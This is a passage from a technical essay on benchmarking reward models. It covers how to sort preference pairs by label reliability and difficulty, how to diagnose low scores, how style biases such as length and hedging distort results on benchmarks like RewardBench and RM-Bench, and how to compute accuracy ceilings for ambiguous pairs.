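| 2, 2, 2, −2, −2 | Disputed | Diverging | Keep, strength 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | Disputed | Not diverging | Keep, strength 1 |

Strength is also a poor guide to difficulty. Someone misled by the careful tone of the $48 answer may well call it much better. A plain average of strengths can also favour the response with fewer votes, as when three people slightly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other. Agrawal and Mamidi note that the sign of the published strength in the HelpSteer2 preference data can differ from the majority vote.

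Response time is another possible measure of strength, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) warn that response time also depends on the person and the task, so they compare times only within similar groups, such as the answers of one annotator.

Many datasets have no repeated comparisons but have a quality rating for each response, so a tester can sort pairs by the gap between the two ratings. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) sorts UltraFeedback this way. In one of the easiest pairs, the prompt asks the model to reply "OK". The response that did so got a 10, and the one that offered help instead got a 2. The paper describes the pairs with the smallest gaps as "subtle or ambiguous", but those are the two cases a tester most needs to separate.

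Rating gaps can't separate the three subsets. In the HelpSteer2 data, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Annotators had no overall preference in 7.4% of pairs even though the ratings differed by at least one point.

Ratings may also be less stable than comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five art experts judged paintings both ways. The researchers repeatedly split the experts into two groups, whose rankings correlated at 0.836 when based on comparisons and 0.757 when based on ratings.

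### Agreement among models

Models make it easy to collect many judgments of the same pair. In an early example, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, which means that the models on average scored the rejected response above the preferred one, even after training on those labels.

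To check what the average margins meant, the researchers asked GPT-4 to label held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of those with the highest. The researchers also trained new reward models on separate slices of the data. Training on the fifth with the lowest margins produced a model less accurate than guessing, and training on the next fifth produced one with about 50% accuracy. They called the lowest fifth incorrect, the next fifth ambiguous and the rest normal. In one ambiguous pair, with an average margin of 0.0027, a user asks for help with a running routine and both replies ask what the user has in mind.

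This scheme has no category for hard pairs. If all ten models score long answers higher, the discount pair gets a negative average and is put in the incorrect group. The researchers found that flipping the labels in that group improved accuracy overall, but for this pair it would replace a correct label with a wrong one. The check with GPT-4 can't rule this out, since GPT-4 may also rate long answers higher.

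A large margin does not show that people agree, either. Zhang and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. It gave its preferred response an average win probability of 84% on pairs with a clear human preference, and still 76% on pairs that most annotators had called ties.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a much more varied panel of 21 language-model judges. They selected a pair if at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict chose the less popular response. This gave 11,524 of 50,013 pairs, or 23.0%. They warn that disagreement alone does not make a question subjective, and their results support this. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer. A pair with one correct answer and one wrong answer has a reliable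 label however much the judges disagree, so it belongs in the hard subset.

The researchers also showed seven people 21 of the cases on which models disagreed. On average, two people chose the same response 57.6% of the time. Model disagreement can therefore be a sign of human disagreement, but the researchers picked the cases themselves, so the rate may not hold for the other pairs.

### Training dynamics

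Another method follows a model's predictions during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced it for classification tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they recorded the probability p that the model gave to the labelled answer. For E epochs, they computed

confidence = (1/E) · Σ p

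variability = √( (1/E) · Σ (p − confidence)² )

Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. For a preference pair, p can be the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins. The numbers below are invented.

| Pair | p after each of five epochs | Confidence | Variability |
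|---|---|---|---|
| Nosebleed | 0.85, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Nosebleed with the wrong label | 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Birthday | 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.53, 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Discount | 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The names describe how one model learns, although they resemble "distinct", "ambiguous" and "hard". The discount pair is correctly labelled but falls near the mislabelled nosebleed pair. The birthday pair divides people, but its variability is low because the model's probability settled near 50%.

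Experiments with real data show both problems. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and those examples moved towards low confidence. They used this result to build a detector for bad labels and checked its output by hand. Of the examples it flagged, 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of unflagged examples. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) also describes hard-to-learn examples as often mislabelled.

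Swayamdipta and colleagues also compared their measures with human agreement on SNLI. Agreement was high where the model's confidence was high and often low where confidence was low. After accounting for confidence, variability added little information about whether people agreed. The model's predictions fluctuate on examples in their "ambiguous" region, but people may find those examples clear.

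*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) applies similar ideas to preference data. It defines robust pairs as the half with the lowest training loss, non-robust pairs as the half with the highest loss, and ambiguous pairs as the half whose loss varies most. The first two halves cover the whole dataset, so every ambiguous pair is also robust or non-robust. These groups can help explain how training works, but they don't divide a test set into separate subsets.

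Using training dynamics to sort the test pairs requires training a model on them. This must be a separate model from the one being tested, which would otherwise have been trained on the answers.

### Pairs built to be difficult

A tester can also write hard pairs on purpose, for example by inserting a small error into a copy of a correct solution and making the faulty copy longer and more polished. Nobody then has to infer the label or the difficulty from votes or model scores. Several benchmarks in the next section use such pairs.

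The way the pairs are constructed can reveal the label. If the polished response is always wrong, a model can do well by choosing the plainer one without finding any error. Cao and colleagues found signs of this in their pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark with deliberate style differences. They had judges compare responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and then learned a weight for each attribute from labelled examples. This raised average agreement with the labels by 5.49 points across 17 datasets, but by 3.99 points when RM-Bench was excluded. If every dataset counts equally, the gain on RM-Bench alone was about 29 points. The researchers attribute the larger gain on RM-Bench to clear style differences that make the labels easy to predict. A tester can reduce the problem by including pairs in which the polished response is correct.

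### Circular sorting

It is tempting to run a good model on the test set and call a pair hard when the model disagrees with its label. Suppose a test has 10,000 pairs, of which 5% have the wrong label. A sorting model correctly identifies the better response in 95% of pairs, and its errors have nothing to do with the label errors. It will disagree with the labels on two groups of pairs:

- 475 pairs where the model is right and the label is wrong (0.05 × 0.95 × 10,000)
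- 475 pairs where the model is wrong and the label is right (0.95 × 0.05 × 10,000)

Half of the supposedly hard pairs are therefore mislabelled. A perfect model would score 50% on them, because it would rank all 950 correctly but half the labels are wrong. A model that guesses would also score 50% on average, as would any model whose errors are unrelated to those of the labels and the sorting model. If such a model is right with probability a, its expected score is 0.5 · a + 0.5 · (1 − a) = 0.5.

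A better sorting model makes this worse. If e is the share of wrong labels and a is now the sorting model's accuracy, the mislabelled share of the disagreements is

e · a / ( e · a + (1 − e) · (1 − a) )

| Accuracy of the sorting model | Mislabelled share of the "hard" pairs, with 5% wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

The annotator's and the sorting model's errors are often related, because the same features mislead people and models. If both prefer the $48 answer, the discount pair goes into the distinct subset with a wrong label. A model that solves the problem correctly then loses a point on a supposedly easy pair.

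Removing every disagreement causes the opposite problem. In the example, only 25 of the remaining 9,050 labels would be wrong, but the test would no longer include any correctly labelled pair that the sorting model got wrong. *VA-Judger* (2026) used a similar filter on training data for a reward model for video with sound. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched human judgments on only 60% of 200 hard pairs, so people labelled all 9,146 hard pairs. Gemini then wrote explanations, and the filter kept 4,436 that agreed with the human choice and passed other checks. This may suit training, which needs consistent explanations, but a test needs many of the pairs the filter removes.

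Sorting the pairs with the model being tested is even worse. If "hard" means that the model got the pair wrong, its accuracy on hard pairs is 0% by definition. Models closely related to the sorting model are also at a disadvantage, because they tend to repeat its errors. Chen and colleagues had good reason to sort pairs by the reference model's log-probabilities, since they wanted to know which misranked pairs DPO could correct, but those groups would not give a fair comparison between unrelated models.

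### Selecting pairs by disagreement between models

Selecting the pairs before anyone labels them can avoid some of these problems. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with ten reward models in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They put each model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and computed its margin for every pair of responses. For every two models, they chose the ten response pairs on which the margins differed most. If one model's margin is 0.3 and the other's is −0.4, the difference is 0.7. The 45 combinations of two models gave 450 response pairs, which the language model Claude Sonnet 4 then judged.

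Because the selection doesn't use labels, it doesn't over-select mislabelled pairs, as selecting by disagreement with a label does. If the judge errs at random on 5% of pairs, about 5% of the selected pairs will have wrong labels. But people may also disagree about the pairs on which models disagree. Luo and colleagues made the judge choose a winner every time, so even ambiguous pairs got a label.

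Agreement with the judge ranged from 24.9% to 91.6%, and the average over the ten models was 49.9%. The design almost guarantees that average, because when two models choose opposite responses, the judge must agree with exactly one of them. The lowest score therefore doesn't mean that the model is worse than guessing on ordinary pairs, and it could rise if the models it was compared with were replaced by weaker ones.

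Each model's figure comes from only 90 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points for a model near 50%, which is too wide to separate models in the middle of the list. The results still show how much the selection of pairs matters. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, although it had ranked much higher on RewardBench 2, which uses a fixed set of items.

### A procedure for sorting pairs

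The following procedure keeps reliability and difficulty separate. Its thresholds are judgment calls, and a tester with a larger budget could make them stricter.

1. **Choose the pairs without using labels.** If models help to find difficult pairs, use several from different families. Leave out the models under test and any that share their base model or preference data.

2. **Collect at least five votes per pair.** Show the responses in random order, hide other people's votes and allow "no preference". Accept the label if all five agree. If four agree, collect five more votes and require at least eight of ten. Under this rule, 12% of coin-flip pairs pass, compared with 38% under a plain four-of-five rule, while 89% of pairs with a 90% vote share still pass. Set aside pairs that most people call ties.

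3. **Find out why the other pairs failed.** An expert should examine any that have a checkable answer. If annotators split because some missed an error, the expert can settle the label and the pair is a candidate for the hard subset. If competent people still disagree after seeing the relevant facts, the pair is ambiguous.

4. **Sort the reliable pairs by difficulty.** One option is to ask a panel of at least ten models unrelated to those under test. A pair could count as distinct if at least 90% of the panel chooses the better response, and as hard if fewer than two-thirds do. Report the pairs in between separately instead of forcing them into a subset.

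5. **Have experts re-check every hard pair.** They should not see the label or the panel's choices. Swayamdipta and colleagues worked this way when two of them re-annotated 100 examples from each of two datasets, and after discussion they agreed on 96%. Experts should also check a random sample of distinct pairs, where they may find answers that fooled both the annotators and the panel.

6. **Fix the thresholds before testing any model.** Otherwise a tester can adjust them until a favoured model looks good. Publish the individual votes, as the developers of *ZooWork-ShopRanker* did with their judges' verdicts, so that others can sort the pairs again under a different rule.

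## Reading the scores on distinct and hard pairs

Distinct and hard pairs both have reliable labels, so a wrong ranking on either is a real mistake by the model or the person running the test. A working preference model should rank nearly all distinct pairs correctly, and a low score on them usually means something basic has gone wrong. A model that does well on distinct pairs but badly on hard ones probably either rewards something that tends to accompany quality, such as length, or misses small faults.

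### Low scores on distinct pairs

Guessing gives 50%, so a score far below that has a systematic cause. The labels are the first thing to check. If the tester's code reads the wrong column of the dataset as the chosen response, a model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly will score 5%. When a share f of the labels is reversed and the model's true accuracy is a, the expected score is

a · (1 − f) + (1 − a) · f

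A model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly will score only 68% if 30% of the test labels are reversed, which makes it look mediocre. Reading a few dozen pairs will usually reveal the problem. For example, a reversed pair about nosebleeds would have "Many people have noses" in the chosen response. If a model scores 5%, running a second model that does well on other tests helps locate the reversal. If the second model also scores 5%, the test labels are reversed. If it scores 95%, the first model may have learned from reversed training labels, or the code may flip the sign of its scores.

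Reversed labels occur in public training data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) discarded pairs that failed their checks from a large collection of preference pairs. Their reward models improved at every stage when they also trained on discarded pairs with the labels reversed, which suggests that many of the original labels named the worse response.

A wrong chat template can also lower the accuracy score. The template's markers show the model where the user's message ends and the answer begins. A reward model computes its score at the last token, so if the tester omits a closing marker that was always present in training, the model scores the answer at a different token than it did in training. Scoring the same nosebleed answers with the documented template and with the tester's own shows whether the template is the cause, because only the formatting differs.

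Another set-up mistake is to score a DPO model without the reference model that its reward depends on. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) scored four DPO models both ways. Leaving out the reference model lowered average accuracy from 58.8% to 44.6% for one and from 57.5% to 47.8% for another. Their pairs were difficult, but the same mistake could push a sound model below chance on distinct pairs too.

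Truncation, which cuts off text beyond a length limit, can make a pair impossible to rank. Suppose the limit is 4,096 tokens, and a user pastes in a 5,000-token lease and then asks when the rent is due. The model receives neither answer, so it gives the right date and a wrong one the same score. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, found that truncation had made the two responses identical in 2,504 of their 77,012 training pairs (3.25%).

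If truncation causes ties in 10% of the distinct pairs in a test, and the model ranks 95% of the others correctly, its accuracy is 85.5% when ties count as errors, so exact ties are worth counting. Truncation near the end of a response doesn't cause a tie, but it may remove the wrong final answer that decided the label. Rescoring the longest pairs with a higher length limit tests for both problems.

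If accuracy is low in only one domain, the model may not have learned that domain. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reward model UltraRM-13B ranked 96.1% of ordinary chat pairs correctly but only 45.8% of safety pairs. In about two-thirds of the safety pairs, the chosen response refuses a harmful request. A prompt might ask how to make a bomb, with a refusal as the chosen response and instructions as the rejected one. A model that has learned only to reward helpful answers would rank the instructions higher. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar gap for Rubric-RM-4B, which scored 91.1% on chat and 46.7% on safety.

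A developer can test this explanation by adding training data from the weak domain and checking whether accuracy improves. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, then added code and finally safety data. Its accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs fell from 71.9% before this training to 68.9% after mathematics and 68.0% after code was added, then rose to 82.2% with safety data.

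A score near 50% in every domain suggests that the model has not learned the preference at all. Testing it on some of its training pairs helps explain why. If it ranks only half of those correctly, training failed, or the layer that produces the score did not load and contains random numbers. If it ranks nearly all of them correctly, it has memorized the training pairs without learning anything that carries over to new ones. An easier test replaces the rejected response with an answer to a different prompt. If the question is about nosebleeds and the model can't rank the nosebleed advice above a birthday message, it hasn't learned that an answer should address the question.

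### The gap in RewardBench

RewardBench, released in March 2024, made it easy to compare many models on pairs of different difficulty. Lambert and colleagues designed some subsets so that many models would reach nearly 100%, while the best models got only 60% to 70% on others. The Chat category has 358 pairs, including 100 that compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, about 70% of them from adversarial sets, in which the rejected response may look good but answer a slightly different prompt.

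| Model | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 98.0% | 43.5% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 97.5% | 60.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 59.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 35.5% | 59.7% |

Starling-RM-7B-alpha was almost perfect on Chat and worse than guessing on Chat Hard. The smallest Qwen model was worse than guessing on Chat and better than guessing on Chat Hard. It scored 35.5% on Chat's 358 pairs, which guessing would almost never produce, so something led the model to favour the worse answers. A preference for short or plain responses could explain both of its scores. That preference would lower its Chat score if the better answers there tend to be fuller, and raise its Chat Hard score if the worse answers there tend to be more polished.

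The scores can't confirm this, because Chat and Chat Hard differ in their prompts and sources as well as in difficulty. Finding the cause of a gap in scores requires pairs that differ in only one respect.

### Crossing style with correctness

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench in October 2024 to separate style from correctness. For each of 1,327 prompts, it has a correct and an incorrect response, or a safe and an unsafe one. For chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with factual errors, and people checked both. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to find a right one and a wrong one. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons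 per prompt:

- Easy comparisons, where the correct response has the more elaborate style
- Normal comparisons, where both have the same style
- Hard comparisons, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style

RM-Bench uses the same errors in all three groups, and most of them are subtle. Its Easy comparisons are easy only because of style, so they are not distinct pairs.

In one of the paper's examples, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gives a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raises its score by 0.19, to 4.66, which is 0.18 above the correct sentence. If the clause added the same 0.19 to the correct sentence instead,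 that sentence would score 0.20 above the short wrong one. The model would then seem to detect the error well, even though the error would account for only 0.01 of the gap.

The same design works for other hard pairs. For the discount pair, the tester would add a worked solution that reaches $50 and a bare answer of "$48." Across many such sets, the pattern of accuracies suggests a cause:

| Wrong answer more elaborate | Same style | Correct answer more elaborate | Likely cause |
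|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The model detects the error but gives style more weight |
| Low | About 50% | High | The model misses the error and follows style |
| High | High | Low | The model penalizes elaborate answers |
| Low | Low | Low | The model shares the mistake, such as adding 20% back to $40 |

It is also useful to add the Easy and Hard accuracies, because each Hard comparison has an Easy counterpart with the two styles exchanged. If a model's scores are unrelated to correctness, it loses on Hard comparisons whatever accuracy it gains from style on Easy ones, so the sum should be about 100%. Any excess over 100% is evidence that the model responds to correctness.

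Wang and colleagues give the scores needed for this check. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, and averaged its RM-Bench results over five training runs:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy + Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 120.4% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% | 102.1% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% | 110.1% |
| Harmful requests, where refusing is correct | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 196.0% |
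| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% | 171.2% |

On code, the model detects almost no errors. Its 73.0% on Easy comparisons comes from style, so it isn't evidence of partial competence. On chat, the model detects many errors when the answers match in style, but it usually ranks the wrong answer higher when style favours that answer. The model recognizes refusals of harmful requests regardless of style, probably because a refusal and a harmful answer differ greatly in content.

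### Changing the training data

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the model less dependent on style. For each training pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would affect the model's errors on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They used these estimates to reweight the training data and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard comparisons but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy ones. Accuracy on Normal comparisons barely changed, going from 70.6% to 69.1%.

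The Normal score gives no sign that the model became better at finding errors, though a tester who saw only the Hard score might conclude that it had. The main change was that style had less influence, most clearly on chat, where Easy and Hard accuracy ended up almost equal at 65.5% and 65.9%. On code, all three scores stayed within a point of their starting values, because removing a bias can't help a model that misses the error. Wang and colleagues chose the weights using RM-Bench, so its Hard score is not an independent test of the method.

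The change had a serious side effect on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct response answers the question and the incorrect one refuses. When the correct response was the more elaborate one, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, because the new weights had greatly reduced the influence of those pairs. When they restored the pairs' original weight and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, which confirmed that the reduced weight had caused most of it. The gain on Hard comparisons remained.

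### Length and confident tone

Favouring longer responses helps a model on ordinary pairs because they are chosen more often. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the longer response was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, so always picking the longer response would beat guessing on all of them. But newer models do not always favour longer responses.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). They compared both correct versions with the same incorrect answer, so any difference in accuracy came from the rewriting.

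An older model based on DeBERTa scored at chance when the correct answer was ordinary but much better when it was wordy, because the model rewarded length. Several newer models became less accurate when the correct answer was wordy. Fein and colleagues note that developers had trained these models on data chosen to reduce the preference for length, and in some cases the training appears to have overcorrected. A test in which the wrong answer is always longer would miss this bias against long answers.

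Confident tone needs a separate test. In a pair about the capital of Australia, the chosen response might be "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" and the rejected response "The answer is Sydney." Fein and colleagues added this kind of hedge to the start of answers from four question sets. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong and only one was hedged, all five models tended to prefer the confident one, although false confidence is more likely to mislead a reader.

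The same method works for fluency. A tester can rewrite the correct answer in clumsy but clear English, leave the wrong answer unchanged and compare the margins before and after. The rewrite must keep the content the same, because if it drops a step or changes a number, the comparison no longer isolates fluency.

Fein and colleagues also tested for a bias by changing the model's internal state. For length, they averaged the state over wordy correct answers and over ordinary ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the state h before the model computed its score:

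h_new = h − (p · h) p

If removing a direction makes the model treat wordy and ordinary answers alike, the model was using that direction to reward or punish length. Removing it reduced the length bias without lowering accuracy on ordinary answers, and a similar change reduced the bias against hedging. The method worked less well for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, which suggests that no single direction captures sycophancy.

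### Small errors

A model may also fail on hard pairs when the two responses don't differ in style. Examples are the Schrödinger pair that differs in one word, and a correct function paired with one that returns the wrong result only for an empty list. To test for this, one can copy the correct response and insert a single error. Normal comparisons in RM-Bench come close to this test. In the original results, the highest average accuracy was 74.7%, and mathematics and code were the hardest domains.

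A separate correctness score does not necessarily help. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, so in principle it could give a wordy wrong answer a high verbosity score and a low correctness score. Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores separated good responses from bad ones only on safety. On mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

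The model may not have learned the relevant fact, or it may have learned the fact but failed to use it. Adding the fact to the prompt can help distinguish these cases. If a note that the cat illustrates superposition widens the margin, the model probably hadn't learned the fact. If the margin stays at 0.01, the model did not check the answer against the fact even when the prompt supplied it.

Another approach is to look for the information inside the model. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that does this instead of measuring pairwise ranking. The researchers keep the reward model fixed and train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal state after the model has read a prompt and one response. The probe predicts a label for one of six qualities, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. The easy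 version has two classes for each quality, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a class in between.

According to the paper's text, the average accuracy of GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B falls from 79.6% on the easy version to 64.5% on the hard one, but the results table gives 67.0% for the hard version and lists 64.5% for a different model. Part of the drop is expected because random guessing is right 50% of the time with two equally common classes and 33% with three. The scores for individual qualities are more informative than the average, with harmlessness falling only from 90.9% to 87.3% and correctness from 72.6% to 51.5%.

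These figures can't replace accuracy on distinct and hard pairs. A probe might find signs of correctness in the reward model's internal state that the scoring layer doesn't use, so the model could do well on MRMBench and still rank the wrong answer first. A probe is therefore useful after a model has failed on hard pairs. If the probe succeeds, changing how the model computes its score might be enough. If the probe fails too, the model may need better training data or a stronger base model.

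### One instruction among several

Some hard pairs turn on a single requirement in the prompt. In this invented example, both responses are short and give sensible advice:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Give two tips for sleeping better in at most 15 words. Don't mention screens. | Keep a fixed bedtime and skip coffee after lunch. | Keep your bedroom cool and avoid screens for an hour before bed. |

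Deleting "Don't mention screens" and scoring both responses again shows whether the instruction had any effect. If the margin is −0.4 both with and without it, the instruction had no effect. If the margin is −0.4 with it and −1.1 without it, the instruction moved the scores in the right direction, but not enough to change the ranking. Both cases count equally as errors when accuracy is calculated.

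Even the strongest reward models have trouble with precise instruction following. The best model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper scored 67.8% on it in RewardBench 2, a later benchmark, compared with 97.3% on safety. Most items in that benchmark require picking the best of four responses, where guessing gives 25%, but the gap between the two scores still shows a clear weakness.

### Newer scores on the same benchmarks

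The top model on RM-Bench scored 46.6% on Hard comparisons when the benchmark came out. The table includes both that result and scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, which appeared in July 2025.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
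| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The best model is less dependent on style and also better at finding errors, since its Normal accuracy is 22 points higher than the 2024 model's. Easy accuracy was already high and rose by only 9 points.

Training data accounts for much of the progress. The V2 models were trained on 26 million selected pairs. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters and matched an older 70-billion-parameter model on Hard comparisons. The 40M version was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The base model matters too, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen versions were trained on the same 26 million pairs but their Hard scores differ by 16 points.

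More careful labeling also raised scores. In one experiment, Liu, Zeng and colleagues started from a reward model that averaged 71.0% across several benchmarks. Adding pairs labeled by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4%. When annotators also had guidelines for each pair and could use search engines and run code, the average reached 74.2%. Without these tools, an annotator may miss the same small errors that the model misses.

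Some preference models still scored lower on hard pairs than on easy ones in 2026. The Gemma model that Wang and colleagues trained that year on an older public dataset got 87.6% on Easy comparisons and 42.4% on Hard ones before they changed the weights. *Beyond Rubrics* reports that Rubric-RM-8B scored 92.3% on Chat and 74.2% on Chat Hard in RewardBench. That gap is smaller than the gap most of the leading models had in 2024.

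*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance on RewardBench as close to saturation, and the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 97.8%. Researchers still report both RewardBench and RM-Bench, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* did in November 2026. A high Hard score on RM-Bench shows only that a model handles differences in length and Markdown, the styles the benchmark varies. Fein and colleagues found biases against hedging in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with 86.5% in the table.

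### When the labels follow surface features

People also like long, clear and well-organized answers. If the labels reflect that, a model that rewards those features may still be predicting preferences correctly. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, studied this among clinicians who compared answers to medical questions and rated each answer's accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to 2.

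The researchers tried to predict the preferred answer in 5,168 comparisons from different sets of features. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Length, clarity and completeness together reached 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. Whether an answer refused to help or sent the patient to other care reached only 0.0002, so it had almost no predictive value.

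The paper calculates the 51.6% share for length, clarity and completeness by dividing their fit of 0.588 by 1.139, the sum of the three separate fits. This does not mean that these features decided half of the preferences. All the features together reached a fit of only 0.731, well below the sum, so the groups largely predict the same votes. Accurate answers were often clear and complete as well. Adding the other features to accuracy and harmlessness improved the fit by 0.180.

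Calling all three features "surface" is also debatable. Only length can be measured without understanding the answer. The clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and an answer about chest pain that omits a warning sign is incomplete in a way that could harm someone.

The clinicians chose the answer they had rated less accurate in only 2.1% of votes, and the one they had rated less harmless in only 4.0%. Many votes were between answers with equal ratings, and excluding these raises the figures to about 3% for accuracy and 7% for harmlessness. The rates could well be higher on hard pairs, where a tester has looked for cases in which the worse answer is more attractive.

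The objection is strongest when neither response contains a checkable fault. If a user wants a detailed explanation, preferring the longer of two correct answers is reasonable, and a model that does the same has made no mistake. The objection is much weaker for the discount pair, which has one correct answer. If that pair's label followed the majority of people who judged in a hurry, it would reward a model for the bias the pair should detect.

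## Reading the score on ambiguous pairs

Even a perfect model's ranking of an ambiguous pair will often differ from the label, because another annotator might have chosen the other response. The right comparison for the score on this subset is therefore the accuracy ceiling rather than 100%. The ceiling is the highest accuracy expected of a perfect model, given how people produced the labels.

### The accuracy ceiling

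Suppose a fraction p of annotators prefer response A, and one randomly chosen annotator supplies the label. A model that ranks A first matches the label with probability p, and a model that ranks B first matches it with probability 1 − p. The best a model can do is rank the more popular response first, which gives an expected accuracy of max(p, 1 − p). If 60% of annotators prefer A, that comes to 60%. Over K pairs, the ceiling is the average:

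ceiling = (1/K) · Σ max(p, 1 − p)

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, express the same limit as a lowest possible error rate, the average of min(p, 1 − p). If a test has 40 pairs with p at 0.5, 40 at 0.6 and 20 at 0.7, the lowest possible error rate is 42%, so the highest possible accuracy is 58%. A model that scores 55% is only three points below that.

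Using the majority of several votes as the label raises the ceiling, because a majority is more likely than a single vote to name the more popular response:

| Share who prefer A | One vote | Majority of 5 votes | Majority of 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 83.7% | 98.3% |

These figures don't apply if the tester calls a pair ambiguous because its five votes split three to two. When p is 0.6, the votes split three to two for A with probability 0.346 and for B with probability 0.230. Among the pairs that split this way, the majority favours A in 0.346 / (0.346 + 0.230) = 60% of cases, which is no better than a single vote. For any p, this ratio simplifies to p.

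A simulation in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) illustrates how low the ceiling on accuracy can be. It used a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true rewards for 300,000 response pairs and drew one label per pair from the Bradley-Terry formula. In 33.6% of pairs, the label favored the response with the lower reward, so even the model that defined the true rewards would score only 66.4% against these labels. The figure depends on the scale of that model's rewards, so it doesn't show how often people disagree. Smaller reward models trained on the noisy labels still picked better responses as the number of labels grew.

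### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

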